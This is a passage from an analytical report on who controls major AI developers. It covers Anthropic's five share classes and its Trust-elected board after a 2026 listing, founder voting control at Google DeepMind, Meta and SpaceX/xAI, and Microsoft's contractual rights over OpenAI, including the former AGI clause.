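The trustees' best-documented influence is their choice of directors. In October 2026 the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If loops is right about Liddell's seat, the Trust elected both. Narasimhan runs a company that must prove its drugs are safe before selling them. That experience is useful for the committee, though neither he nor Liddell made his career in AI research. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

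## Anthropic's five share classes after the 2026 listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. *Anthropic IPO*, Bercea's guide for investors, takes its main figures from the final prospectus. The company and its seven co-founders sold 980 million shares for $81.34 billion. About $79.4 billion of that, before fees, was for new shares, and nearly $2 billion went to the co-founders for some of their own shares. In a separate private sale, seven technology companies, most of them suppliers, paid $26 billion for non-voting stock. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion.

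Public investors got very little control of Anthropic. Before the listing, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve a special share that would give the founders a majority of the votes on most matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its separate right to elect most of the board.

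### What each class carries

The cover of Anthropic's October registration statement describes five classes of common stock. Only one was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
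| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (the Founder LLC) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Classes A and N carry all the economic value, while T, F and E exist only to allocate votes. A Class N share usually converts into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, but Class A shares do not convert into any other class.

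The conversion rule matters because so much of the stock is Class N. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Subtracting those holdings and the shares the other six companies bought in the private sale leaves at most about 9.3 billion Class A shares out of 13.22 billion. The 980 million shares in the public offering are about 7% of the company and carry about 5% of the general vote. If Amazon, Google and the other partners sold all their shares to the public, the founders would still have 50.1% of the vote, but the 980 million shares would carry less than 4%, because the remaining 49.9% would be split among more Class A shares.

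### Four directors for the Trust, three for the general vote

Anthropic's Trust chooses a majority of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes that shareholders cast on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. These powers are separate, so the founders cannot use their 50.1% to elect the whole board, and the Trust has no say when shareholders vote on an ordinary resolution.

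Zinner, working from the final prospectus, reports that the Trust picks four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. Some accounts say the Trust picks only three, but the registration statement gives it a majority of the authorised seats, so it must pick at least four. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they can fill the other three seats without anyone else's support.

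Someone might count only three Trust seats for two reasons. One of the four was still empty in late October, so only three of the Trust's directors were serving. The Trust also needs further approval for one of its four choices, so it can make only three alone.

The registration statement expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise, and they can choose the directors who oversee management. Bilanz, by contrast, had described the Trust as able to stop company decisions.

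### How the founders keep 50.1%

An ordinary shareholder's percentage falls whenever the company issues new shares. The Class F share avoids this because its number of votes is not fixed. If there are *n* Class A votes, the single Class F share carries

(50.1 / 49.9) × *n*, or about 1.004*n* votes.

With 9.3 billion Class A shares, the Class F share has about 9.34 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share immediately gains about 1.004 billion votes. Anthropic's founders can sell or give away their ordinary shares and keep the Class F majority, whereas founders at some other companies hold shares with ten votes each and lose votes as they sell.

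Suppose each of the seven founders owns 240 million ordinary shares, 1.68 billion in total, and later gives away 80% of them. The fully diluted column below uses the 18.14 billion shares that would exist if Anthropic delivered all the options and other stock it has promised.

| | Founders' shares | Share of outstanding stock | Share of fully diluted stock | Votes from Class F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
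| Before the gift | 1.68 billion | 12.7% | 9.3% | 50.1% |
| After the gift | 336 million | 2.5% | 1.9% | 50.1% |

Any Class A shares the founders keep apparently add to the 50.1%. On these figures, the founders would have about 59% of the general vote before the gift and 52% after it.

This wide gap between votes and ownership changes the founders' incentives, in a partly reassuring way. A decision that costs shareholders $10 billion would cost founders with 2.5% of the stock about $250 million, so they could afford to put safety ahead of earnings. But they would not be disinterested in the way the trustees are meant to be, because 336 million shares at $83 are still worth about $28 billion, or $4 billion for each founder. With such a small stake, they would also lose less from a bad decision, whether it was too cautious or not cautious enough.

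### Founder deadlock and the end of Class F

Dario and Daniela Amodei share the Founder LLC with five other co-founders: Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. The seven decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, so any four of them can direct all 50.1%. The Amodeis would need two of the others to join them.

If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Popular AI. Suppose one founder has left and the remaining six split three against three over a merger. If 70% of the Class A votes favour the merger, 70% of the Class F votes also count in favour, so the merger wins 70% of the total. The Class A shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are deadlocked. Three founders who expect outside investors to agree with them have little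 reason to compromise with the other three.

The rule counts only continuing founders, so each departure leaves the same 50.1% with fewer people. With five founders left, three would be enough. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic through Class F for an indefinite period, until enough of them have left and the Trust takes over.

Without Class F, public shareholders would presumably elect the three directors the founders now choose, but the Trust would still elect four. No other holder would then have a majority of any kind. The Trust's independence may therefore matter more in twenty years than it does now, although the next few years of AI development could be more dangerous.

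### The employees' vote on one director

The extra approval applies to one "designated" director among the Trust's four. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice of this director or its attempt to remove the director without alleging misconduct. If the committee does so, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision.

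One seat can determine who controls the board, even though the Trust elects four of the seven directors. For example, the founders' three directors might want to release a model while three of the Trust's directors want to delay it. If the Trust's fourth director, the designated director, sides with the founders, the board approves the release by four votes to three. The trustees could then try to replace that director with someone more cautious, but the director stays if the committee refuses and the employees back the committee.

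This is at least one way for the founders and employees to overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz says they can. However, while the employees can keep a designated director in office, the summary gives no sign that they can nominate one of their own. The trustees can also remove the director for misconduct without asking the employees. The process cannot start unless the committee objects, so it matters who its members are. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the requirement that independent directors oversee nominations. If Anthropic used that exemption, its own managers could sit on the committee that checks the Trust.

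There is a good argument for consulting employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 in September, and many know more about its models than any trustee does. They could protect the company from trustees who chose badly or lost interest in the mission. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. An orderly vote on one director is a better way to express that kind of disagreement.

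But the employees have much more money at stake than the trustees. On the first day of trading, directors, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. The Trust's designers gave its members no financial interest so that they could accept a costly delay. The employee vote gives people who would lose money from such a delay a say over the director who might decide whether to delay.

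### What became of the shareholders' override

By September, the shareholders' supermajority termination right could exist only in the unpublished Trust Agreement. loops thought Anthropic might publish the agreement during the listing. It is uncertain whether the right survived, and how safe the Trust is from everyone else depends on this.

If the power did survive, outside investors probably cannot use it alone. Press reports had put the threshold at 85% of the voting power. If the agreement counts votes as a general shareholder vote does, everyone outside the Founder LLC has at most 49.9%, so no supermajority is possible without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. On this reading, investors might have been able to use the power against the founders before the listing, but they no longer can.

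The agreement might instead leave out Class F and count only ordinary voting shares. Holders of 85% of Class A could then end the Trust, and the founders could block this only if they held more than 15% of that class. With 1.68 billion shares they would have about 18%, just enough. After giving away 80% of their shares they would have less than 4%, so outside investors could end the Trust over their objections if the recipients of those shares agreed. An outsider cannot tell which group the trustees have to worry about without knowing how the agreement counts votes. In 2023 Morley and colleagues called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment", and an adjustable threshold made sense for an experiment. Doubt about the terms is harder to justify now that the public owns shares in a company worth $1.1 trillion.

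### Who would have to agree

Stokel-Walker (2026) asks in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* who can refuse when money and Anthropic's mission conflict. The answer depends on the decision. The table assumes a full board and omits the unpublished details of the termination right.

| Decision | Agreement needed |
|---|---|
| Replace a trustee when a term ends | A majority of the trustees |
| Replace the chief executive | Four of the seven directors |
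| Change the public purpose in the charter | A board majority, then a majority of the general vote |
| Sell the company by merger | A board majority, then a majority of the general vote |

Trustees serve one-year terms that their colleagues can renew without limit. They must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment, but shareholders have no vote on it. Trustees who want to replace a colleague can therefore wait until the term ends and choose someone else. When Anthropic filed the prospectus, one of the five places was vacant, so three of the four trustees made a majority.

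With all four of its board seats filled, the Trust's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if the other three directors all objected. In late October one of the four seats was empty, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three others, including Amodei, so a motion to dismiss him would have failed on a tie. Filling that seat is the most useful thing the trustees could do to make their power effective. Even after a successful vote, the founders could keep Amodei on the board by electing him to one of their three seats. The staff could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

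Under Delaware law, the directors must approve any change to the company's purpose and put it to shareholders, who must then pass it. The founders can pass an amendment by themselves, but their three directors need at least one of the Trust's four to propose it. The designated director is again the obvious person to persuade. The Trust's directors can propose an amendment without the founders but cannot pass it. Employees may also have a vote, because Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections.

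A merger follows the same two steps. A buyer who tried to bypass the board by purchasing every Class A share on the market would have only 49.9% of the general vote and no influence over the Trust's four seats. The founders and the Trust can each block a sale, and the founders need the support of only one of the Trust's directors to carry one out.

The founders therefore have the advantage when a question goes to shareholders, and the Trust has it when the board can decide alone. The board can make most decisions about AI safety, such as how long to test a model or whether to pause its training, without a shareholder vote. The Trust therefore has the stronger formal position on the decisions it exists to influence, provided that it fills its seats and its directors vote together.

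### Protection or entrenchment

Anthropic discloses its directors' balancing duty on the cover of its registration statement and lists its governance structure among the risks of buying the stock. Buyers therefore had fair warning that the board might turn down profitable business. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a *New York Times* report, predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it spent billions of dollars.

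Supporters of founder control can argue that it makes that patience possible. Investors in most listed companies can vote out directors who sacrifice this year's earnings, or sell to a bidder who promises not to. Neither threat works against Anthropic. If its managers delay a model for six more months of testing, a fall in the share price cannot take away their majority. Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns, but adds that it concentrates authority in a small group.

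Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, objects more bluntly that nobody can outvote Dario Amodei and the other six founders. The Class F share protects whatever the founders decide from investors' objections, whether that is a long safety delay or a rushed release. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments in February 2026, before the founders had this share. Class F would not have prevented that decision and would have made it harder for shareholders to reverse.

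The arithmetic of Class F guarantees the founders' entrenchment, but whether the structure protects the mission depends mostly on the founders' judgment or the Trust's willingness to oppose them. The founders' public record is mixed. The Trust has no public record of opposing them, and it left seats empty that would have given it a majority.

The founders' judgment matters a great deal for the pace of Anthropic's work. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's business plan centres on AI that speeds up its own development, and the company expects to lose to rivals without it. The plan fits the founders' belief that they must lead the field to make it safer.

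An investor who thought the plan too dangerous could buy Class A shares but could not use them to change the company's course. The listing did make it much easier for such an investor to sue over how the directors balanced profit against the public benefit. At Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion in May, shareholders needed about $19 billion of stock to bring such a suit. Now that the company is listed, they need $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. They would still have to overcome Delaware's standard for judging these decisions, which is lenient towards directors.

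## Labs under a founder or a parent company: Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects most of the board. Google, Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent of the Trust. Fried and Reiter call people like the trustees "mission guardians", meaning people with no financial stake who can override investors for the sake of the organisation's purpose. Without a guardian, an AI laboratory answers to whoever controls the company that owns it. That is Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX. Alphabet owns Google's laboratory, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, keep control through shares with extra votes.

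### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to get a guardian for the lab. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for $400 million, according to Tim Smith of Sifted, though other estimates go up to $650 million. Facebook had held talks with DeepMind the year before, so the founders were in a good position to set terms.

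DeepMind's leaders asked for a degree of independence from Google and to keep their headquarters in London, according to *Book Review*, an assessment of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. Google also promised an ethics board. Suleyman pressed for it harder than the other leaders did, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography. But Analytics India Magazine notes that the board's membership and duties were never clear, and outsiders could not tell whether it had ever objected to anything.

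DeepMind's managers then tried to negotiate a firmer arrangement, proposing a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* The founders reportedly argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense after all the money it had put in. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, and an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives was to check the safety of DeepMind's research.

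DeepMind could do little to contest this. Before the sale it could have gone to another buyer, but afterwards Google owned it and had the right to decide whatever the terms left open, which under a phrase like "a degree of independence" was almost everything. Even a precise promise would have been hard to enforce, because a wholly owned subsidiary acts through directors its parent can replace, and they are unlikely to sue the parent.

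Even so, Smith reports that DeepMind ran largely independently until about 2023. Google had good reason to allow this, since the researchers were scarce and could leave. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, DeepMind had real authority without formal authority, and it kept that authority only while Google found the arrangement useful. The success of ChatGPT led Google to merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

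Hassabis may not have needed much pushing. Five months after ChatGPT appeared, he told Mallaby "This is wartime" and accused OpenAI and Microsoft of parking their tanks on the lawn. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same competitors and needed someone else to pay for its computers. OpenAI had roughly the legal form DeepMind's founders wanted, but its nonprofit board still had to take Sam Altman back.

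In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reported that he became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory. The change followed model delays and a string of prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan 2026). Hassabis may have wanted the move, since he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, both signed the announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis 2026). But nobody outside Alphabet had to agree to it, whereas at Anthropic at least one director chosen by the Trust would have had to agree.

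### How ten votes a share give control

A founder can control a listed company without owning most of it. Suppose the founder holds a fraction *x* of the equity, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds shares with one vote. The founder then casts 10*x* votes for every 1 − *x* that the others cast, so the founder's fraction of the total is

10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*).

This exceeds one half when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means when *x* is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

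| Founder's share of the equity | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 13.5% | 60.9% |
| 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 76.9% |

More generally, if the founder's shares carry *n* votes each, the threshold for control is 1/(*n* + 1). With 20 votes per share, a founder could control the company while owning less than 5% of it.

A founder who holds just over 9.1% of the equity in ten-vote shares has a majority of the votes but bears only about an eleventh of any loss. The other shareholders, who cannot outvote the founder, bear the rest. The founder can still lose that majority, because ten-vote shares usually become ordinary shares when sold, and new share issues dilute the founder along with everyone else. Anthropic's Class F share avoids both problems.

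### Meta's outvoted majority

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg held 341.8 million ten-vote shares and 0.6 million ordinary shares in April 2026. These gave him 13.5% of the equity and 60.8% of the votes. The formula fits closely because he owns 99.8% of the ten-vote class. He could sell about a third of his shares and still hold a majority of the votes.

Other shareholders put ten proposals to a vote at the annual meeting in May 2026, and all of them failed. *Meta AGM Results* gives the percentages, but Meta does not break them down by share class, so the outside investors' support has to be calculated. According to Meta (2026), 1,758 million ordinary shares and 342 million ten-vote shares were present or represented, carrying 5.18 billion votes in total. Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion of those votes, which leaves 1.76 billion, or 34%, for everyone else. If he opposed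 a proposal that won 26.5% of the total, at least 78% of the other votes (26.5/34) supported it. The true figure is higher if some of the shares present did not vote on that proposal.

| Proposal | Support among all votes | Minimum support among votes other than Zuckerberg's |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 80% |
| One vote for every share | 26.5% | 78% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 59% |
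| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 30% |
| Data protection and generative AI chatbots | 6.6% | 19% |

According to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, the proposal for equal votes asked Meta's board to phase out the ten-vote shares, ideally within seven years. The proposal was non-binding, so the board could have ignored it even if it had passed. If every share had carried one vote at that meeting, at least 65% of votes would have been in favour.

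Meta's board argues that the share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term, and that independent directors look after the other shareholders' interests. Eleven of the twelve nominees in 2026 were independent by the usual definition, but all of them depended on Zuckerberg's votes. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, kept his seat with 82.7% of all votes. This implies that he had the support of at most 49% of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's.

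This control means that investors cannot overrule Zuckerberg on spending. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an investor in Meta, published an open letter called *Time to Get Fit*. He asked the company to limit its investment in Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, to $5 billion a year. He also asked for job cuts, and Meta cut thousands of jobs within weeks, so Zuckerberg was willing to listen to investors. But in 2025 Reality Labs accounted for 18% of Meta's costs, or about $21 billion. Zuckerberg's share of that, through his stake in the company, was less than $3 billion.

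### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report. These reporting duties are stricter than those Delaware imposes on Anthropic.

xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays a CNBC report that found the change in state records. Musk's lawyers seem to have missed it, because they were still describing xAI in court as a public benefit corporation a year later. Someone who controls a company's votes can easily remove its stated public purpose.

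xAI acquired the owner of the social network X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the three companies as under common control, so Musk was on both sides of each deal. The xAI laboratory now belongs to a Texas corporation whose shareholders are also invested in rockets, satellites and a social network.

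### Musk's votes

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. According to the registration statement, Musk would hold 82.4% of the votes after the sale, or 82.3% if the banks bought the extra shares they had an option on. SpaceX (2026) reports that they did. He has about 46% of the equity, counting 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will keep only if he meets performance and other conditions. The formula would give a holder of 46% of the equity nearly 90% of the votes. Musk has fewer because other people own some of the ten-vote Class B shares and some of his own shares are ordinary Class A.

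SpaceX's charter makes Musk much less likely to eventually lose control by selling shares than he would be with ten-vote shares alone. The Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is currently five of eight. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. In the extreme case, the owner of one share, priced at $135 in the offering, could choose most of the board of a company worth more than $1.7 trillion. In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors objected to this rule and to the unequal votes (CII, 2026).

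Only a majority of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns 91.6% of them. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which the overseers of several investment funds concluded that he can lose his job only if he votes against himself. In early 2024 he wanted less control at Tesla, about 25% of the votes, which he described as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

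SpaceX also makes it hard for shareholders to sue or to put proposals on the ballot. Its bylaws require a shareholder or group of shareholders to hold 3% of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf. That stake is worth about $53 billion at the offering price, whereas $2 million of shares is enough for a suit over the balancing duty at a listed Delaware PBC. Anyone who wants a vote on a proposal must have held the same 3% for six months and must canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The other shareholders together hold less than 18% of the votes, so the proposer has to canvass Musk. These rules rest on laws Texas passed in 2025, and SpaceX expects a court challenge to the one on proposals.

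### Speed and safety at xAI

Musk reorganised xAI nine days after SpaceX bought it. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that half of the founding team had left by then, including Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk told the staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He divided the company into four main areas, none of them safety: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and a project to build a software company run by AI agents.

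Former employees told TechCrunch that the safety organisation had become a "dead org". Musk replied that safety was everyone's job, and that Tesla and SpaceX made the safest cars and rockets without a safety team. Rockets are a poor comparison, because a failed launch is immediately obvious and costs SpaceX a lot of money, while much of the harm from a chatbot falls on people who have no dealings with the company.

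Grok had already caused harm of that kind. It generated more than a million sexualised images, including manipulated pictures of minors, according to the OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026). The entry also reports former employees' claims that Musk had encouraged weaker safeguards. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. These accounts are allegations by former employees who may have grievances. Musk's instruction to put speed first is firmer evidence because he published the meeting himself.

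Musk made large spending decisions just as quickly. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* reported in April 2026 that some SpaceX engineers preferred rival coding tools to Grok. The gamble in the headline was apparently SpaceX's arrangement with the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought.

### How companies with unequal votes perform

Unequal votes are common in the technology industry. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found them at nearly half of the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2021, and at a much smaller share of other companies. In his figures, companies with unequal votes did not generally have lower returns in the first three years after listing. The founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on extra votes, so these returns do not prove that founder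 control helps.

Companies with unequal votes do worse relative to their peers as they age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, 2018) found that they start out with higher valuations than similar companies with equal votes, but lose this advantage about six to nine years after listing. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely, 2019) found a similar decline and concluded that older companies with unequal votes also become less efficient than their peers. *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), by Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders keep their extra votes for ever traded at a significant discount to those whose extra votes expire.

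A likely reason is that a founder's special insight into the business goes out of date while the founder's votes stay the same. Google listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both are well past the age at which the average advantage disappears. SpaceX listed only this year but is more than twenty years old, and the studies do not settle whether time since listing or time since founding matters more. Companies also vary a lot around the average. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, and 41% of its revenue that year was operating profit. More importantly for AI, these studies measure a company's value to its shareholders, which can rise while the company harms other people.

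### One owner whom nobody can stop

A founder with a majority can halt a dangerous project whatever investors think, and it is clear who is responsible. A court or regulator investigating SpaceX knows to question Musk, whereas outsiders still do not know whether OpenAI's managers or its Safety and Security Committee ordered the pauses of 2026. Musk would also lose more money than anyone else if an accident ruined SpaceX, because his shares, including those he has yet to earn, were worth about $800 billion at the offering price.

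That stake gives him no reason to prevent harm that does not affect the share price, so having an identifiable owner helps mainly when someone outside the company can penalise him. SpaceX's limits on lawsuits remove one way for its shareholders to do so, but not for regulators or the people in Grok's images.

Inside the company, safety depends on the judgment of the person who controls it and on what employees dare to tell him. An engineer with a safety concern at OpenAI or Anthropic can approach a committee chair or a trustee who does not report to the chief executive. Such people have little public record of overruling managers, but an engineer at xAI who thinks Musk is wrong has nobody comparable to approach.

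Giving every share one vote would not fill this gap. Outside investors at Meta voted overwhelmingly to end Zuckerberg's control, but most of them rejected both of the AI proposals in the table. They may have disliked the wording, and they were voting on reports, not on whether to release a model. Still, there is little sign that they would be more cautious about AI than he is. A better addition would be a guardian with a narrow veto over dangerous releases and the right to see test results. The veto would put an obstacle in the way of a reckless founder while seldom affecting a careful one.

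The case for trusting a particular founder also weakens over time. SpaceX's charter lets Musk pass Class B shares to family members and certain trusts without losing the ten votes per share. Investors who accept the structure because they trust Musk could eventually have his heirs in control of the company.

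## Microsoft, Amazon and Google: influence by contract

Unlike Musk and Zuckerberg, who control their companies through votes, Microsoft, Amazon and Google cannot use their large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic to elect directors. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI when the 2025 restructuring closed, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no votes in its board elections.

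Microsoft, Amazon and Google influence AI developers through contracts for computing power, technology and money. In Grossman and Hart's terms, a contract gives its holder specific rights, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. But a specific right can strongly influence a board's decisions if the developer cannot do without the company that holds it.

### What Microsoft obtained from OpenAI

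Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 (Edwards, 2025, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*). OpenAI needed money for computing but thought building products would distract it from research, so it planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. According to Fortune, the deal gave Microsoft extensive rights over OpenAI's work and limited OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

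That limit gave Microsoft a strong position when OpenAI wanted to restructure. After nearly a year of negotiations, Microsoft supported the new structure and lifted the limit, and OpenAI (2025) announced a revised contract on the same day. The companies amended the contract again in April 2026, and Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) published the amendment in identical words.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
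|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Through 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if sooner | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models for use in other software | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |
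| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Computing | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |

In October Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it take on OpenAI's computing contracts before any other supplier could. In return for the freedom to buy from others, OpenAI promised Microsoft a very large amount of business.

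The research rights matter for safety because they cover OpenAI's confidential methods, as well as models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft may therefore have rights to a model that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has stopped OpenAI from releasing. The companies have published only summaries of the contract, which leave open whether Microsoft could offer such a model to its own customers.

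### AGI as a trigger

For years Microsoft's contract with OpenAI contained a clause that would have cancelled Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained the logic of such clauses in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). In their model, an entrepreneur without money needs an investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things, such as seeing a favourite project through. The best decision for both together depends on circumstances they cannot describe in a contract, but they can name an event that usually accompanies those circumstances and that a court could check. If neither party would decide well in every case, the best contract may leave control with one party until the event occurs and then pass it to the other.

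Under an ordinary loan, the borrower runs the business while it keeps up its payments, and the lender can take over if it defaults. Under the AGI clause, control would instead have moved after a success. Microsoft could exploit the technology until AGI, and the nonprofit would then have decided who could use it.

Much depends on the trigger, as a made-up example shows. Suppose Microsoft would always sell a model widely and the nonprofit would always restrict its use. The figures are the total benefit to everyone.

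| | Sell widely | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model (90% likely) | 100 | 40 |
| AGI (10% likely) | −200 | 60 |

If Microsoft always decides, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. If the nonprofit always decides, it is 42. A clause that transfers control to the nonprofit exactly when AGI arrives raises it to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96. If the test for AGI is wrong with probability *q*, the expected benefit is 96 − 80*q*, which is better than leaving Microsoft in charge as long as *q* is below 32.5%.

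The clause can therefore work even with a fairly inaccurate test, provided that the errors are honest. It does much worse if one party controls the answer. A nonprofit that could declare AGI whenever it liked would do so at once, and the result would drop to 42. If Microsoft could dispute every declaration forever, the result would be 70. In both cases, a simple, unconditional contract could achieve just as much.

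OpenAI and Microsoft had strong reasons to disagree about whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. On annual revenue of $25 billion, a level OpenAI had passed by February 2026, that is $5 billion a year. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended the payments. OpenAI's definition of AGI leaves open which work counts as economically valuable and how to measure performance. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI had considered declaring AGI early by releasing a coding agent.

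OpenAI and Microsoft tried at least two ways of making it easier to verify that OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information on one of them, a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Applying this test would still require a forecast, because it depended on what the systems could earn rather than on profits already made.

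The profit test was also a poor measure of capability. A model that could help criminals shut down a power grid might earn very little, and Microsoft would then have kept its rights to it. A popular office assistant might earn $100 billion without being able to do most human work. The test suited Microsoft because it would have lost its rights only once OpenAI could afford to pay it in full.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. This took the final decision away from both companies, but OpenAI did not name the panel's members or specify a test in its announcement. The companies also reduced the effect of the panel's decision by allowing Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products to continue after AGI.

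### Dates instead of AGI

The new arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI agreed to buy 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's own chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In late February, Microsoft and OpenAI still said that their definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. In April they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

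Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. They are almost certainly right about the payments and the licence. But Microsoft's research rights were also due to end early if the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement does not mention those rights, so they may still depend on the panel's decision.

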